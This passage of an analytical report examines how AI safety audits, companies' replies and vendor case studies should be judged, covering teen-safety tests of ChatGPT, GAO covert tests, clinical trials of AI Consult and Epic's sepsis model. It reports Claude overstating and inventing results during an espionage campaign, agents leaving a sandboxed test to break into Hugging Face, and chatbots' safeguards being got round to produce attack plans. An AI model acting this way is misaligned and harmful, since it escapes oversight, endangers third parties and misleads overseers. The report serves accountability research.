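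A fix can also move a problem elsewhere. According to The Decoder, Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, in March 2025, but then cited the network's posts on the Russian social network VK. Copilot may not have fully stopped using the websites, either. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, tested four chatbots on 22 April 2025 and found links to Pravda sites in 34 of 416 answers, nearly all of them from Copilot. Most of those answers did not endorse the false claim.

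The Gender Shades researchers did not share their portraits with any company or the public before the repeat test, so the companies could not train their programs on those faces. Companies could still have built a similar set from the paper's description, and Raji and Buolamwini accept that the new programs might do less well on other diverse sets of faces. The improvement was also only in guessing gender, and the companies could have made it without reducing false matches.

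### Other reasons for a change

A product may change between two tests for reasons unrelated to the audit. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5 changed between August and October 2025, and an auditor who had published in September could easily have taken credit for that change.

Chatbots that search the web can give better answers even if the company does nothing. NewsGuard points out that once journalists have refuted a false claim, chatbots begin to find and cite their articles. But the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after it had written about those claims.

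When two audits report different results, the difference may come from the tests rather than from any change to the chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims in 33% of answers. The following month Alyukov and colleagues put the figure at 5%, but they tested four chatbots instead of ten and took only five of their 13 questions from NewsGuard. They also criticized NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions or its scoring rules, and for counting some answers as failures even though the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard's general response to such criticism is that chatbots change over time and that it gives researchers sample questions on request. Without the original questions and scoring rules, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the chatbots and how much from the tests.

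A chatbot that fails a question in one test can pass it in the next by chance. Alyukov and colleagues asked each question several times and compared the answers to see whether they agreed in supporting or not supporting the false claim. Gemini's answers disagreed in 17% of comparisons, and those of the other three chatbots in 3% to 4%. An auditor who retests only the failures will therefore see some of them disappear even if the company has changed nothing, and will miss any new failures among the questions that the chatbot passed the first time.

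Auditors could avoid much of this uncertainty with modest extra effort. They could test every company's chatbot several times before naming any company, which would show how much scores change without publicity. They could also give each company a random half of the questions its chatbot failed and keep the other half secret. If the chatbot later improved only on the first half, the company would have fixed only the questions it was shown.

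## Tests of consumer chatbots and the companies' replies

Few auditors repeat their tests, so most public evidence about a chatbot's safety comes from a single test. News stories about a test often include the company's objections. Common Sense Media's assessment of ChatGPT for Teens is a useful case because OpenAI answered each of four findings separately.

### How Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens

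Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts from 13 July to 17 August 2026. OpenAI announced the teen version on 18 August, and the group ran the same prompts again between 25 August and 28 September. The two rounds used more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half in each.

The most important part concerned mental health. Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists read 390 prompts and decided that 201 called for a crisis resource. Testers sent these from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent. They recorded whether each answer named a crisis hotline, referred the teenager to a specific professional or pointed to a general medical resource, and counted an answer that did none of these as a miss.

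| Share of answers to prompts that needed a crisis resource | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Suggested talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Named a hotline: suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Named a hotline: psychosis | 64% | 32% |
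| Named a hotline: depression | 63% | 3% |
| Named a hotline: substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Named a hotline: eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

The headline finding was that ChatGPT missed 26% of the crisis referrals it should have made after launch, compared with 23% before. The difference is about six prompts and could easily be chance. Most of the answers that lacked a referral still gave some useful advice. Only about 12 of the 201 answers failed to suggest a trusted adult, so at least 40 of the roughly 52 that lacked a referral did suggest one.

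The fall in hotline referrals is harder to dismiss, especially for depression. ChatGPT also asked fewer questions. Before the launch, nearly all its answers to these prompts included one, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but only 13% did afterwards. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks, so the teen settings may not be the cause. The cause should matter little to a parent deciding whether to allow the app.

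The product refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay and generally did not help users harm themselves or engage in disordered eating. It would not tell a 13-year-old the minimum number of calories she could live on, and it repeatedly urged her to tell her mother and see a doctor. The group's clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before the launch. The low rating came mainly from missed referrals and parental controls that did less than parents might expect.

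### OpenAI's replies to four findings

Even hour-long explicit conversations on the new accounts produced no parental alert, which OpenAI blamed on unfinished account linking. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) quotes a company representative as saying that OpenAI first checks the parent's identity, which can take several hours but is often much faster. OpenAI has committed to sending alerts within an hour after that check.

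A delay in linking cannot explain the lack of alerts on accounts that had been linked for more than three hours, unless the checks took even longer. Common Sense Media could publish the linking and conversation times for each account. Only OpenAI can confirm from its logs when each link became active and whether its system detected the danger. But anyone can test whether parents get alerts by linking new accounts, waiting a day and repeating the conversations.

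Two of the four characters the testers played had eating disorders, and OpenAI did not switch on alerts for that subject until 10 September. Common Sense Media gives no dates for these conversations, so some may have taken place too early to produce an alert.

The group says alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is. It points out that the four alerts it received, two before the launch and two after, went to accounts that testers had used for weeks. But those accounts had also been linked for weeks and were on paid plans, whereas the new accounts were free, so any of these differences might explain the alerts. The "two alerts across 450 prompts" in the Tech Times UK headline is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a system designed to alert a parent once about each subject could produce the same total.

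OpenAI's objection also implies that a parent who links the accounts on the evening they become worried may get no warning that night, even if the system works well later.

OpenAI's clearest reply concerns age prediction, which it uses to try to identify teenagers who register as adults. Common Sense Media's testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days on subjects such as middle-school homework and locker combinations. Some prompts stated that the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but OpenAI moved none of the accounts to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried that it relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, so the test may have been too short. Any outsider could settle this by keeping such accounts active for a third week.

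OpenAI added that users receive some extra content protection while they wait, but Common Sense Media saw none. A tester could compare answers on one of these accounts with answers on an account verified as an adult's. Neither experiment would show how often the system misses real teenagers. Measuring that would require users with verified ages and OpenAI's prediction for each of them.

The dispute over homework is about what ChatGPT should do. Parents can set Study Hours, during which a teenager's new chats start in Study mode and ChatGPT gives hints instead of answers. Testers left Study mode in seconds, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment. OpenAI confirmed that it intentionally lets teenagers leave the mode, and said it chose a flexible design after consulting education experts and teenagers. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI's help page describes the feature accurately.

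In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says that parents who take the announcements at face value will expect a chatbot that doesn't simply do the homework. A survey of parents who had read the announcement could test this, but neither side cites one. OpenAI's answer also doesn't explain why ChatGPT completed the homework in all 80 runs with Study mode off, up from about 80% of runs before the launch. It usually showed a reminder about Study mode first.

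OpenAI said that its larger-scale data showed an increase in crisis hotline information displayed to users under 18 during the period, while Common Sense Media measured a decrease. Both could be right, because the result depends on what teenagers talk about. If ChatGPT behaved as it did in the test, and teenagers raised only depression and substance use in equal amounts, the share of answers naming a hotline would fall from 33.5% to 30.5%. If substance use made up 70% of those conversations, the share would rise from about 22% to 42%. OpenAI may also be counting total hotline displays, which could rise simply because more teenagers used ChatGPT once school began.

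To settle the matter, OpenAI would need to show, for each subject, how often ChatGPT named a hotline before and after the launch in conversations that clinicians thought needed one. Nobody outside the company has those figures, but OpenAI could publish them without releasing any conversations.

### Two tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), one of the non-profits that X Corp sued over research, published its first large test of ChatGPT with simulated teenagers in 2025. According to CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, researchers invented three teenagers and wrote 20 prompts for each, on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders or substance abuse. They tried the prompts in conversations of up to two hours, then sent each prompt 20 times through the API. They classed 53% of the resulting 1,200 responses as harmful.

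The sample is in effect smaller than 1,200 answers, because the 20 answers to each prompt tend to resemble each other. If all the answers were unrelated, the standard error would be about 1.4 percentage points. If each prompt always produced the same kind of answer, there would in effect be only 60 observations, and the standard error would be about 6.4 points. The true standard error is somewhere between. Testing through the API is a larger problem, since Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved much worse there than in the chat window.

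OpenAI did not address either point in the statement quoted in FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. It said that conversations can begin harmlessly and move into more sensitive territory, and that "our work is ongoing". It did not say whether it accepted the 53% figure or how quickly it would fix the problems.

In November 2026 CCDH published a second report, *Safety Not Found*, on the protections OpenAI had since promised for children. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), 41% of responses were harmful, rising to 82% when testers used simple ways around the safeguards. ChatGPT almost never alerted a parent. The summary, which gets the group's name wrong, doesn't state how many prompts CCDH used, how it defined "harmful" or whether OpenAI replied.

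The fall from 53% to 41% may not show progress. The earlier figure came from the API, where parental alerts do not exist, so at least part of the new test must have used a different route. The new report also separates ordinary prompts from attempts to get around safeguards. If the 2025 prompts mixed the two, neither 41% nor 82% is directly comparable with 53%.

The new result also fits poorly with Common Sense Media's. One group found that ChatGPT generally gave teenagers no help with self-harm or disordered eating. Less than seven weeks later, the other reported that ChatGPT recommended methods of both. The groups may have used different prompts or defined harm differently, or the product may have changed. They could find out without OpenAI's help by exchanging prompts and scoring each other's transcripts.

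### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026 without telling their makers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two scenarios, an attack with explosives and an attack on the electricity grid. Investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to each. All four at first activated safeguards, such as refusing a request or suspending the account, but within 12 hours each had given information that could help someone carry out an attack.

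ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. They withheld the prompts and did not reveal which chatbot produced which plan. They ran each test only once, so the results give little indication of how often the safeguards fail. Even if such attempts succeeded only half the time, four out of four would succeed 6% of the time.

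The tests also do not measure how much the chatbots added to what an attacker could do without them. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the chatbots combined it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. GAO did not run the same exercise with people who had only a search engine, which would have tested that claim.

GAO printed comments from all four companies as appendices, with six pages from Anthropic and one from SpaceXAI. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that all four companies said their products had improved since the tests. Anthropic also disputed the comparison between models. This would be a strong objection to a ranking of the chatbots, because they faced different scenarios and had one attempt each, but it does not affect the finding that all four failed.

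OpenAI replied that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and judged that three (less than 1%) fell short of its current policy, according to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026). GAO's Kevin Walsh described a similar reply from an unnamed company, whose staff pointed out that about a third of the responses to more than 300 prompts were harmless and another third were refusals. Walsh answered that the investigators still got what they wanted.

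A low failure rate per answer is much less reassuring about an attacker who keeps trying than about a user who asks one bad question and gives up. The attacker needs only a few useful answers and may be able to build a plan from several that each comply with policy. OpenAI also graded its own product against its own rules. Independent experts could grade the whole conversation under a published definition of dangerous help, but they would need the transcripts, which are not public.

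Nobody outside the companies can yet confirm the improvements. GAO is best placed to do so because it holds the original prompts and knows which chatbot received them. It could repeat the tests, add some new prompts and publish the results but not the method.

### When a reply is a good answer

The companies' replies fall into six types. A reply can be true without answering the finding, so the table shows when each type does answer it.

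| Reply | Example | When it is a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| We have fixed it | OpenAI added the linking delay to its help page | The company says what changed and when, and new tests confirm it |
| The method was wrong | OpenAI on unlinked accounts | Correcting the error would change the result |
| The behaviour is intended | OpenAI on leaving Study mode | Users knew about the behaviour beforehand, and the design still does what the company promised |
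| Our own data show otherwise | OpenAI on hotlines | The data measure the same thing as the test, and somebody independent can check them |
| The tested version is out of date | All four companies to GAO | The change affects the flaw, and people now use the changed version |
| No reply | OpenAI on most of CCDH's reports of harmful content | The company has had little time, or an answer would help attackers before a fix |

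OpenAI rewrote the explanation on its help page, but the new wording doesn't shorten the delay. Rewriting the page was the right response if the identity checks really need several hours, though it doesn't help the accounts that had passed the three-hour mark.

A company's objection to a test's method deserves the most attention when the company can say which way the error skewed the result. OpenAI's objection about age prediction meets this standard, because ending a test too early can only make the system look worse. Calling a test "unrealistic" is a much weaker objection unless the company explains what a realistic test would have found.

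A company's claim that the tested version is out of date is nearly always true by the time a careful report appears. GAO tested in the spring, dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November. If readers accepted the claim without evidence, a company could dismiss any slow investigation by continuing to update its product. Common Sense Media finished testing nine days before it published, which made it much harder for OpenAI to give this reply.

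A company's silence is hardest to defend when a user has reported harmful content through its own form. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how researchers used the account of an invented 13-year-old in Dublin to submit reports through OpenAI's channel for users in the European Union. OpenAI may have acted on some of the reports without replying, but a child or parent who got no reply would not know whether anyone had read theirs. OpenAI's statement about ongoing work in 2025 was only slightly more informative than silence, since it neither disputed a finding nor promised a particular change.

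### Holding the testers to the same standard

CCDH has been the most open about its prompts. Its *Fake Friend* (2025), the full report on its first test, prints them in an appendix, so OpenAI or anyone else can repeat the test. Common Sense Media describes its characters and quotes examples. GAO had the strongest reason for secrecy, but ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request.

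Common Sense Media did well to have psychiatrists decide which prompts needed a referral before anyone saw the answers. Checking whether an answer names a hotline also takes little judgement. But the group did not check how often its scorers agreed, which matters more for its findings about tone, such as whether ChatGPT was acting like a friend. Its overall rating is also partly a matter of judgement. Common Sense Media requires products to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, and says it does not calculate its ratings by formula. A parent who thinks 95% is too strict can ignore the rating and use the table of results.

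Common Sense Media's ratings of ChatGPT are a poor guide to how the product changed over time. FOX 29 reported in its story on *Fake Friend* that the group rated ChatGPT a "moderate risk" for teenagers. By October 2025 the rating was High, and a year later it was Unacceptable. The group expanded its tests in the final year and warns against using the last two ratings to measure change in the product.

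Common Sense Media has an unusually mixed relationship with OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation helps fund its Youth AI Safety Institute, which does the testing, and in January 2026 Common Sense Media announced that it had partnered with OpenAI on a measure about young people and AI. Nine months later it urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT. The institute gives ChatGPT 5 a High risk rating despite the OpenAI funding. It rates Claude, whose maker is also a funder, Moderate, which some readers might see as favouritism. Any assessment of an OpenAI product should disclose the past alliance prominently, whichever way it might have influenced the testers.

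CCDH is more open about its interest. In a presentation, CCDH (2026) describes its work as both researching online harms and pressing governments to act, and Newsroom America reports that the group's research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. A campaign group can run a fair test, but it gains from a high percentage, so its definition of "harmful" deserves a close look. GAO has no product to sell or campaign to run, but Maggie Hassan, the senator who requested its investigation, wants new legislation. According to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026), she will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee and plans early hearings on AI. Her statement that a terrorist could obtain a playbook in under 12 hours leaves out GAO's caution that the time could vary with the subject and the user's experience.

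### The limits of simulated users

All three organisations relied on adults posing as other people. There is no good alternative for tests of crisis responses, since nobody could ethically ask a suicidal 13-year-old to test a chatbot. But testers playing a character behave differently from real users, and it isn't always clear in which direction this biases the results.

Common Sense Media's testers sent 450 prompts from one account, and more than half called for a crisis resource. A real teenager might mention self-harm once, indirectly, between questions about homework. The testers were more direct, which should make danger easier to detect and ChatGPT's results better than they would be with real teenagers. But the testers also left ChatGPT's memory on, so earlier conversations could influence later answers. An account that moves through a dozen disorders in a few weeks might look like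 a joke or a test, and ChatGPT might respond less seriously.

Age prediction is especially hard to test with adults posing as teenagers. OpenAI says its system may consider what times of day someone uses the account and what subjects they discuss. Adults can imitate a teenager's questions more easily than months of a teenager's habits. Failing to flag these testers as minors is therefore weaker evidence of a flaw in the system than failing to flag actual 13-year-olds would be.

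Brinsa explains that GAO's characters were meant to look like ordinary people with little knowledge of AI, but professional investigators typed their messages. A real beginner might have given up at the first refusal, and a determined attacker with more time might have got further.

OpenAI's data come from real users, but the company cannot be sure which of them were in danger. In a simulated conversation, the testers know what the character needs because they wrote the story. OpenAI could let outside clinicians read a random sample of teenagers' conversations, with identifying details removed. The clinicians would decide which conversations called for a referral, and only then see ChatGPT's answers. Common Sense Media has asked OpenAI for data that would help independent evaluators build better tests. Privacy is a serious obstacle, because a teenager's account of a crisis can identify them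 even without a name. The clinicians would probably have to work inside OpenAI's systems and publish only totals.

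## Case studies that vendors write about their own products

Vendors have much better evidence of how their AI products perform in ordinary use than outside testers, who can't show this by posing as teenagers or attackers. Vendors publish some of that evidence as case studies, which describe how a particular customer used a product or how somebody abused it. The vendor often chooses the case after seeing how it turned out.

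### Three kinds of case study

Arrangements vary, but this is the usual pattern:

| | Customer story | Study written with a customer | Misuse report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the case | The vendor, from customers willing to be named | Vendor and customer together | The vendor, from the abuse it has detected |
| Who holds the data | Mostly the customer | The customer, which shares some with the vendor | The vendor, though victims may have traces |
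| Who writes it | The vendor | Both | The vendor |
| Who approves it | Vendor and customer | Both | The vendor |
| What readers seldom see | Customers who gained nothing | Studies the partners abandoned | Undetected cases and raw logs |

A true customer story can still be a poor guide to what most customers get. Michigan Public (2026) reported on Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi who heard a sign of a heart defect in an infant. She said she would have missed it on any other day, and credited an AI tool that double-checks her work. Michigan Public also mentioned a randomised trial of the tool, which found no significant effect on how patients fared. A vendor could have published Njeri's account and left out the trial. It could also have picked from many clinics, because the trial's estimates favoured the tool at 14 of 16.

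The tool uses OpenAI's model GPT-4o. In its web article about the tool, OpenAI says that its models' scores on HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI created, doubled between GPT-4o and the later model o3. The clinics were using GPT-4o, so that improvement is not evidence about their results.

### OpenAI and Penda Health

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. As the officer fills in a patient's record, AI Consult checks it in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice.

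*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) is a study of the tool's introduction between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. After some departures, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors graded the written records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

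In the main period, from March, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking a patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. They made treatment errors in roughly 50% of visits, compared with roughly 57% for clinicians without the tool. Two doctors grading the same record often disagreed, but since neither knew which clinicians had the tool, this should not have favoured either group.

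The doctors graded records without seeing the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the errors counted against clinicians without the tool may therefore be things they did but didn't write down. The large improvement in history-taking is consistent with this explanation, but also with better care.

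From March, Penda also coached clinicians to use the tool and showed each one how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. In the first month, before this campaign, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could easily be chance. Korom and colleagues conclude that active support matters. But the clinicians without the tool got no equivalent coaching, so the study can't separate the effect of the software from that of the extra attention.

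Patients did not clearly benefit. Penda reached about 39% of them by telephone eight days later. Among those reached, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance. Patients' reports are also an imperfect measure of good care. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek treatment elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

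Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, including one death in each group. AI Consult had raised red alerts in both fatal cases, but one clinician had no access to them and the other may not have seen them. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. This is reassuring, but it covers only reported events.

OpenAI paid for the study, chose the doctors who graded the records, took part in the analysis and employed seven of the 18 authors. Ten of the others worked for Penda. The paper discloses all this and discusses the lack of a clear benefit to patients, but its abstract leaves that result out. The abstract does report that every clinician with the tool thought it improved care, but it doesn't mention that only 36 of the 57 answered the survey.

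### A trial without OpenAI's money

A second study of AI Consult began enrolling patients on 22 April 2025, four days after the first ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports the results. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design, analysis or publication. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care or having a diagnosis missed.

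Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. But after adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 of the 4,693 patients in the tool group but only 401 of the 4,654 in the other. The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it isn't statistically significant. The researchers planned for enough patients to detect a halving of failures, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

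A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 records and again found better diagnoses and treatment plans with the tool, so OpenAI's choice of graders probably doesn't explain the first study's main result. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre whose staff worked on the trial, put this favourable finding in the headline of *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) and the result for patients in the opening sentence.

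Clinicians often ignored good advice, which may be one reason that better records did not lead to a measurable improvement in health. The panel judged about 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only about 20%. Penda offered no extra incentives to use the tool during the trial. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have learned from using the tool in the earlier study, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

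Reviewers of medical AI often judge independence by authors' employers, funding and declared conflicts, as *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* does. By that standard, the trial was independent of OpenAI, which made the model, but not of Penda, which made the tool. Korom and Kiptinness, who helped to write both papers, hold stock options in Penda.

### Anthropic's report on an espionage campaign

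A misuse report is harder to check than a clinical study, because the company that detected the abuse often holds most of the evidence. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, described suspicious activity the company had noticed in mid-September. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude's coding tool against about 30 targets. It estimated that AI had performed 80–90% of the campaign.

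In the full report, Anthropic said it was publishing the case to help others strengthen their defences. The report described the stages of the operation and included a simplified diagram, but no logs. Despite this stated purpose, it also left out indicators of compromise, the technical traces that defenders use to check whether the same attackers have entered their own systems.

Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted Anthropic's claim that a cyber espionage campaign was 80–90% AI-orchestrated and wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Logs would help, but readers would also need to know what Anthropic was counting. Conventional hacking software already performs most of the steps in many attacks, because it can try thousands of things while a person makes a few decisions.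 Performing 80–90% of the steps would therefore be much less remarkable than making 80–90% of the decisions.

Anthropic made one correction to its post. It had originally written that Claude made thousands of requests per second, and the next day it changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Outsiders could suspect that the first figure was wrong, but only Anthropic had the records to correct it. The company does not appear to have released the logs that Tentler wanted.

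Anthropic had some reason to withhold the full logs, which could identify victims and teach other attackers. It could still have shown them to a neutral investigator, who could have published a finding on whether the 80–90% figure was accurate.

Anthropic's interests are also mixed. Having spies use its product is embarrassing, but the episode also advertises how capable the product is. Anthropic presented it as support for its earlier argument that AI had reached a turning point in cybersecurity. The full report did include the less flattering detail that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results.

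Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic a year later makes it easier to believe that AI agents can do much of the work of an intrusion, but it can't confirm how much they did in 2025. Anthropic has continued to publish misuse reports, and a catalogue kept by the German research organisation Fraunhofer lists 37 group labels for its September 2026 report. With so many cases, readers have less reason to worry that Anthropic picked a single striking one, although they still can't tell how many it left out.

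### Epic's sepsis predictor

Epic, an American medical-records software company, offers hospitals models that predict which patients will deteriorate. The best known predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic measured the accuracy of the first version, released in 2018, at between 0.76 and 0.83. These figures are the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so a coin flip would score 0.5.

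*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 University of Michigan study of 38,455 hospital stays, reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63 for the model. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

Epic told Fierce Healthcare that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do first, and that a higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms. The second point is true, but a higher threshold would also miss more cases. It would not change the 0.63, which summarises performance across every possible threshold. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that customers could see its formula and accuracy figures, but this didn't help anyone who wasn't a customer.

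Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom clinicians missed. The researchers had written that it caught "only 7%". These appear to be the same patients, since 183 is 7% of the 2,552 with sepsis.

Much of the gap in accuracy came from a disagreement about how to identify sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic "isn't wrong", but said it had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

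In 2022 Epic released a new version of the model that used an international clinical definition of sepsis. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that doctors at leading healthcare organisations had helped the company choose the definition. Hospitals could also retrain the model on their own patients. The change of definition closely matches the Michigan study's criticism, so the study probably had some influence, though Epic may have had other reasons.

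Epic's revised sepsis model performed better than the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. Epic's own range for the new version was 0.83 to 0.86, for which the researchers' only source was a video call with two Epic employees. Hospitals using the new version would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

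Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined 22 outside studies of Epic's models. They compared the original sepsis model and four others with the company's figures:

| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Average in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
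| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, to guide end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figure is higher every time, but only slightly for deterioration. A vendor can get such results without cheating. Epic developed its models on data from a small number of hospitals, and models usually do best on patients like those in their training data. Results also vary a lot between hospitals. The first sepsis model scored 0.54 at one hospital and 0.72 at two others in the same study, so even an honestly reported average can mislead a particular buyer.

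### How much radiology evidence comes from outsiders

Radiology has better counts of the published evidence for vendors' products than most fields. van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for published studies of 100 AI products on sale in Europe and found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of them. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the search for 173 products and found that 66% had at least one peer-reviewed paper published by March 2023. European law requires makers to have clinical evidence for such products, but regulators don't make it public, so published studies are often the only evidence a hospital can see.

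The share of independent papers did not rise as the number of papers grew. About 45% of the newer papers had no ties to the vendor, compared with 49% in the first review, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about a quarter of the papers in either review examined whether a product changed doctors' decisions, patients' health or costs. Most of the rest measured how accurately the software read scans or whether it worked at all. The Penda studies show why this gap matters, because clinicians' records improved without any clear change in how patients fared.

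Some subjects have more independent research than others. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review of four companies' products, classes 86% of the literature it covers as independent, but finds that the most favourable claims about one newer use often come from manufacturers. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, also from 2026, describes a sharper disagreement over software that detects inflammation around the heart's arteries. A modelling study led by the developer found the software very cost-effective, while independent assessors thought there was too little evidence to build such a model.

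### Checks that would make a case study credible

The vendor should choose the cases and the measure of success before it knows the results. Agweyu and colleagues did this by registering their trial. A customer story can't meet the standards of a trial, but a vendor could name its next ten customers when they sign up and report on all ten a year later. In its misuse reports, a company could commit to describing every case above a stated level of harm, or at least to publishing the number of such cases.

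A comparison group is easiest to arrange before everyone has the product. After the first Penda study, Korom told TIME that Penda probably wouldn't want its clinicians to be completely without the tool. Penda could also make comparisons easily by running AI Consult silently for clinicians who didn't have access to it and seeing which alerts they would have received. Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals run Epic's models silently before relying on them.

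Outsiders also need a way to check the data. Agweyu and colleagues have published their protocol and the full instructions given to GPT-4o, and they promise to deposit anonymised data from the 2,000 graded cases within a year of publication. Anyone whose request is approved can try a demonstration copy of the system for a $700 set-up fee and up to $500 a month. Patients' full records stay private. These terms would suit many commercial products, and they give outsiders far more access than a document that only customers can read.

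A declaration of interests should include who paid, who selected the cases, who graded the results and who could have stopped publication. Korom and colleagues disclosed that OpenAI had chosen the graders, so later researchers knew what to do differently.

Finally, the partners should agree in writing, before they have results, to publish whatever they find. They should also put the main result where people will read it, as Agweyu and colleagues did when they reported in their abstract that the tool had not reduced treatment failure. A hospital manager who read only the abstract of the earlier study would have learned that AI Consult could prevent errors in tens of thousands of visits a year, but not that patients had felt about the same with or without it.

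## Companies' accounts of their incidents and risks, and outside checks

A company can't choose its accidents the way it can choose which customers to write about, but it usually investigates them itself and decides how much to publish. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers each published a long report, so readers can compare three accounts of the break-in.

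### How the two companies worked out what had happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and separate from one another, but between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that AI agents had run from start to finish. Hugging Face had told law enforcement but did not know which model the attacker was using.

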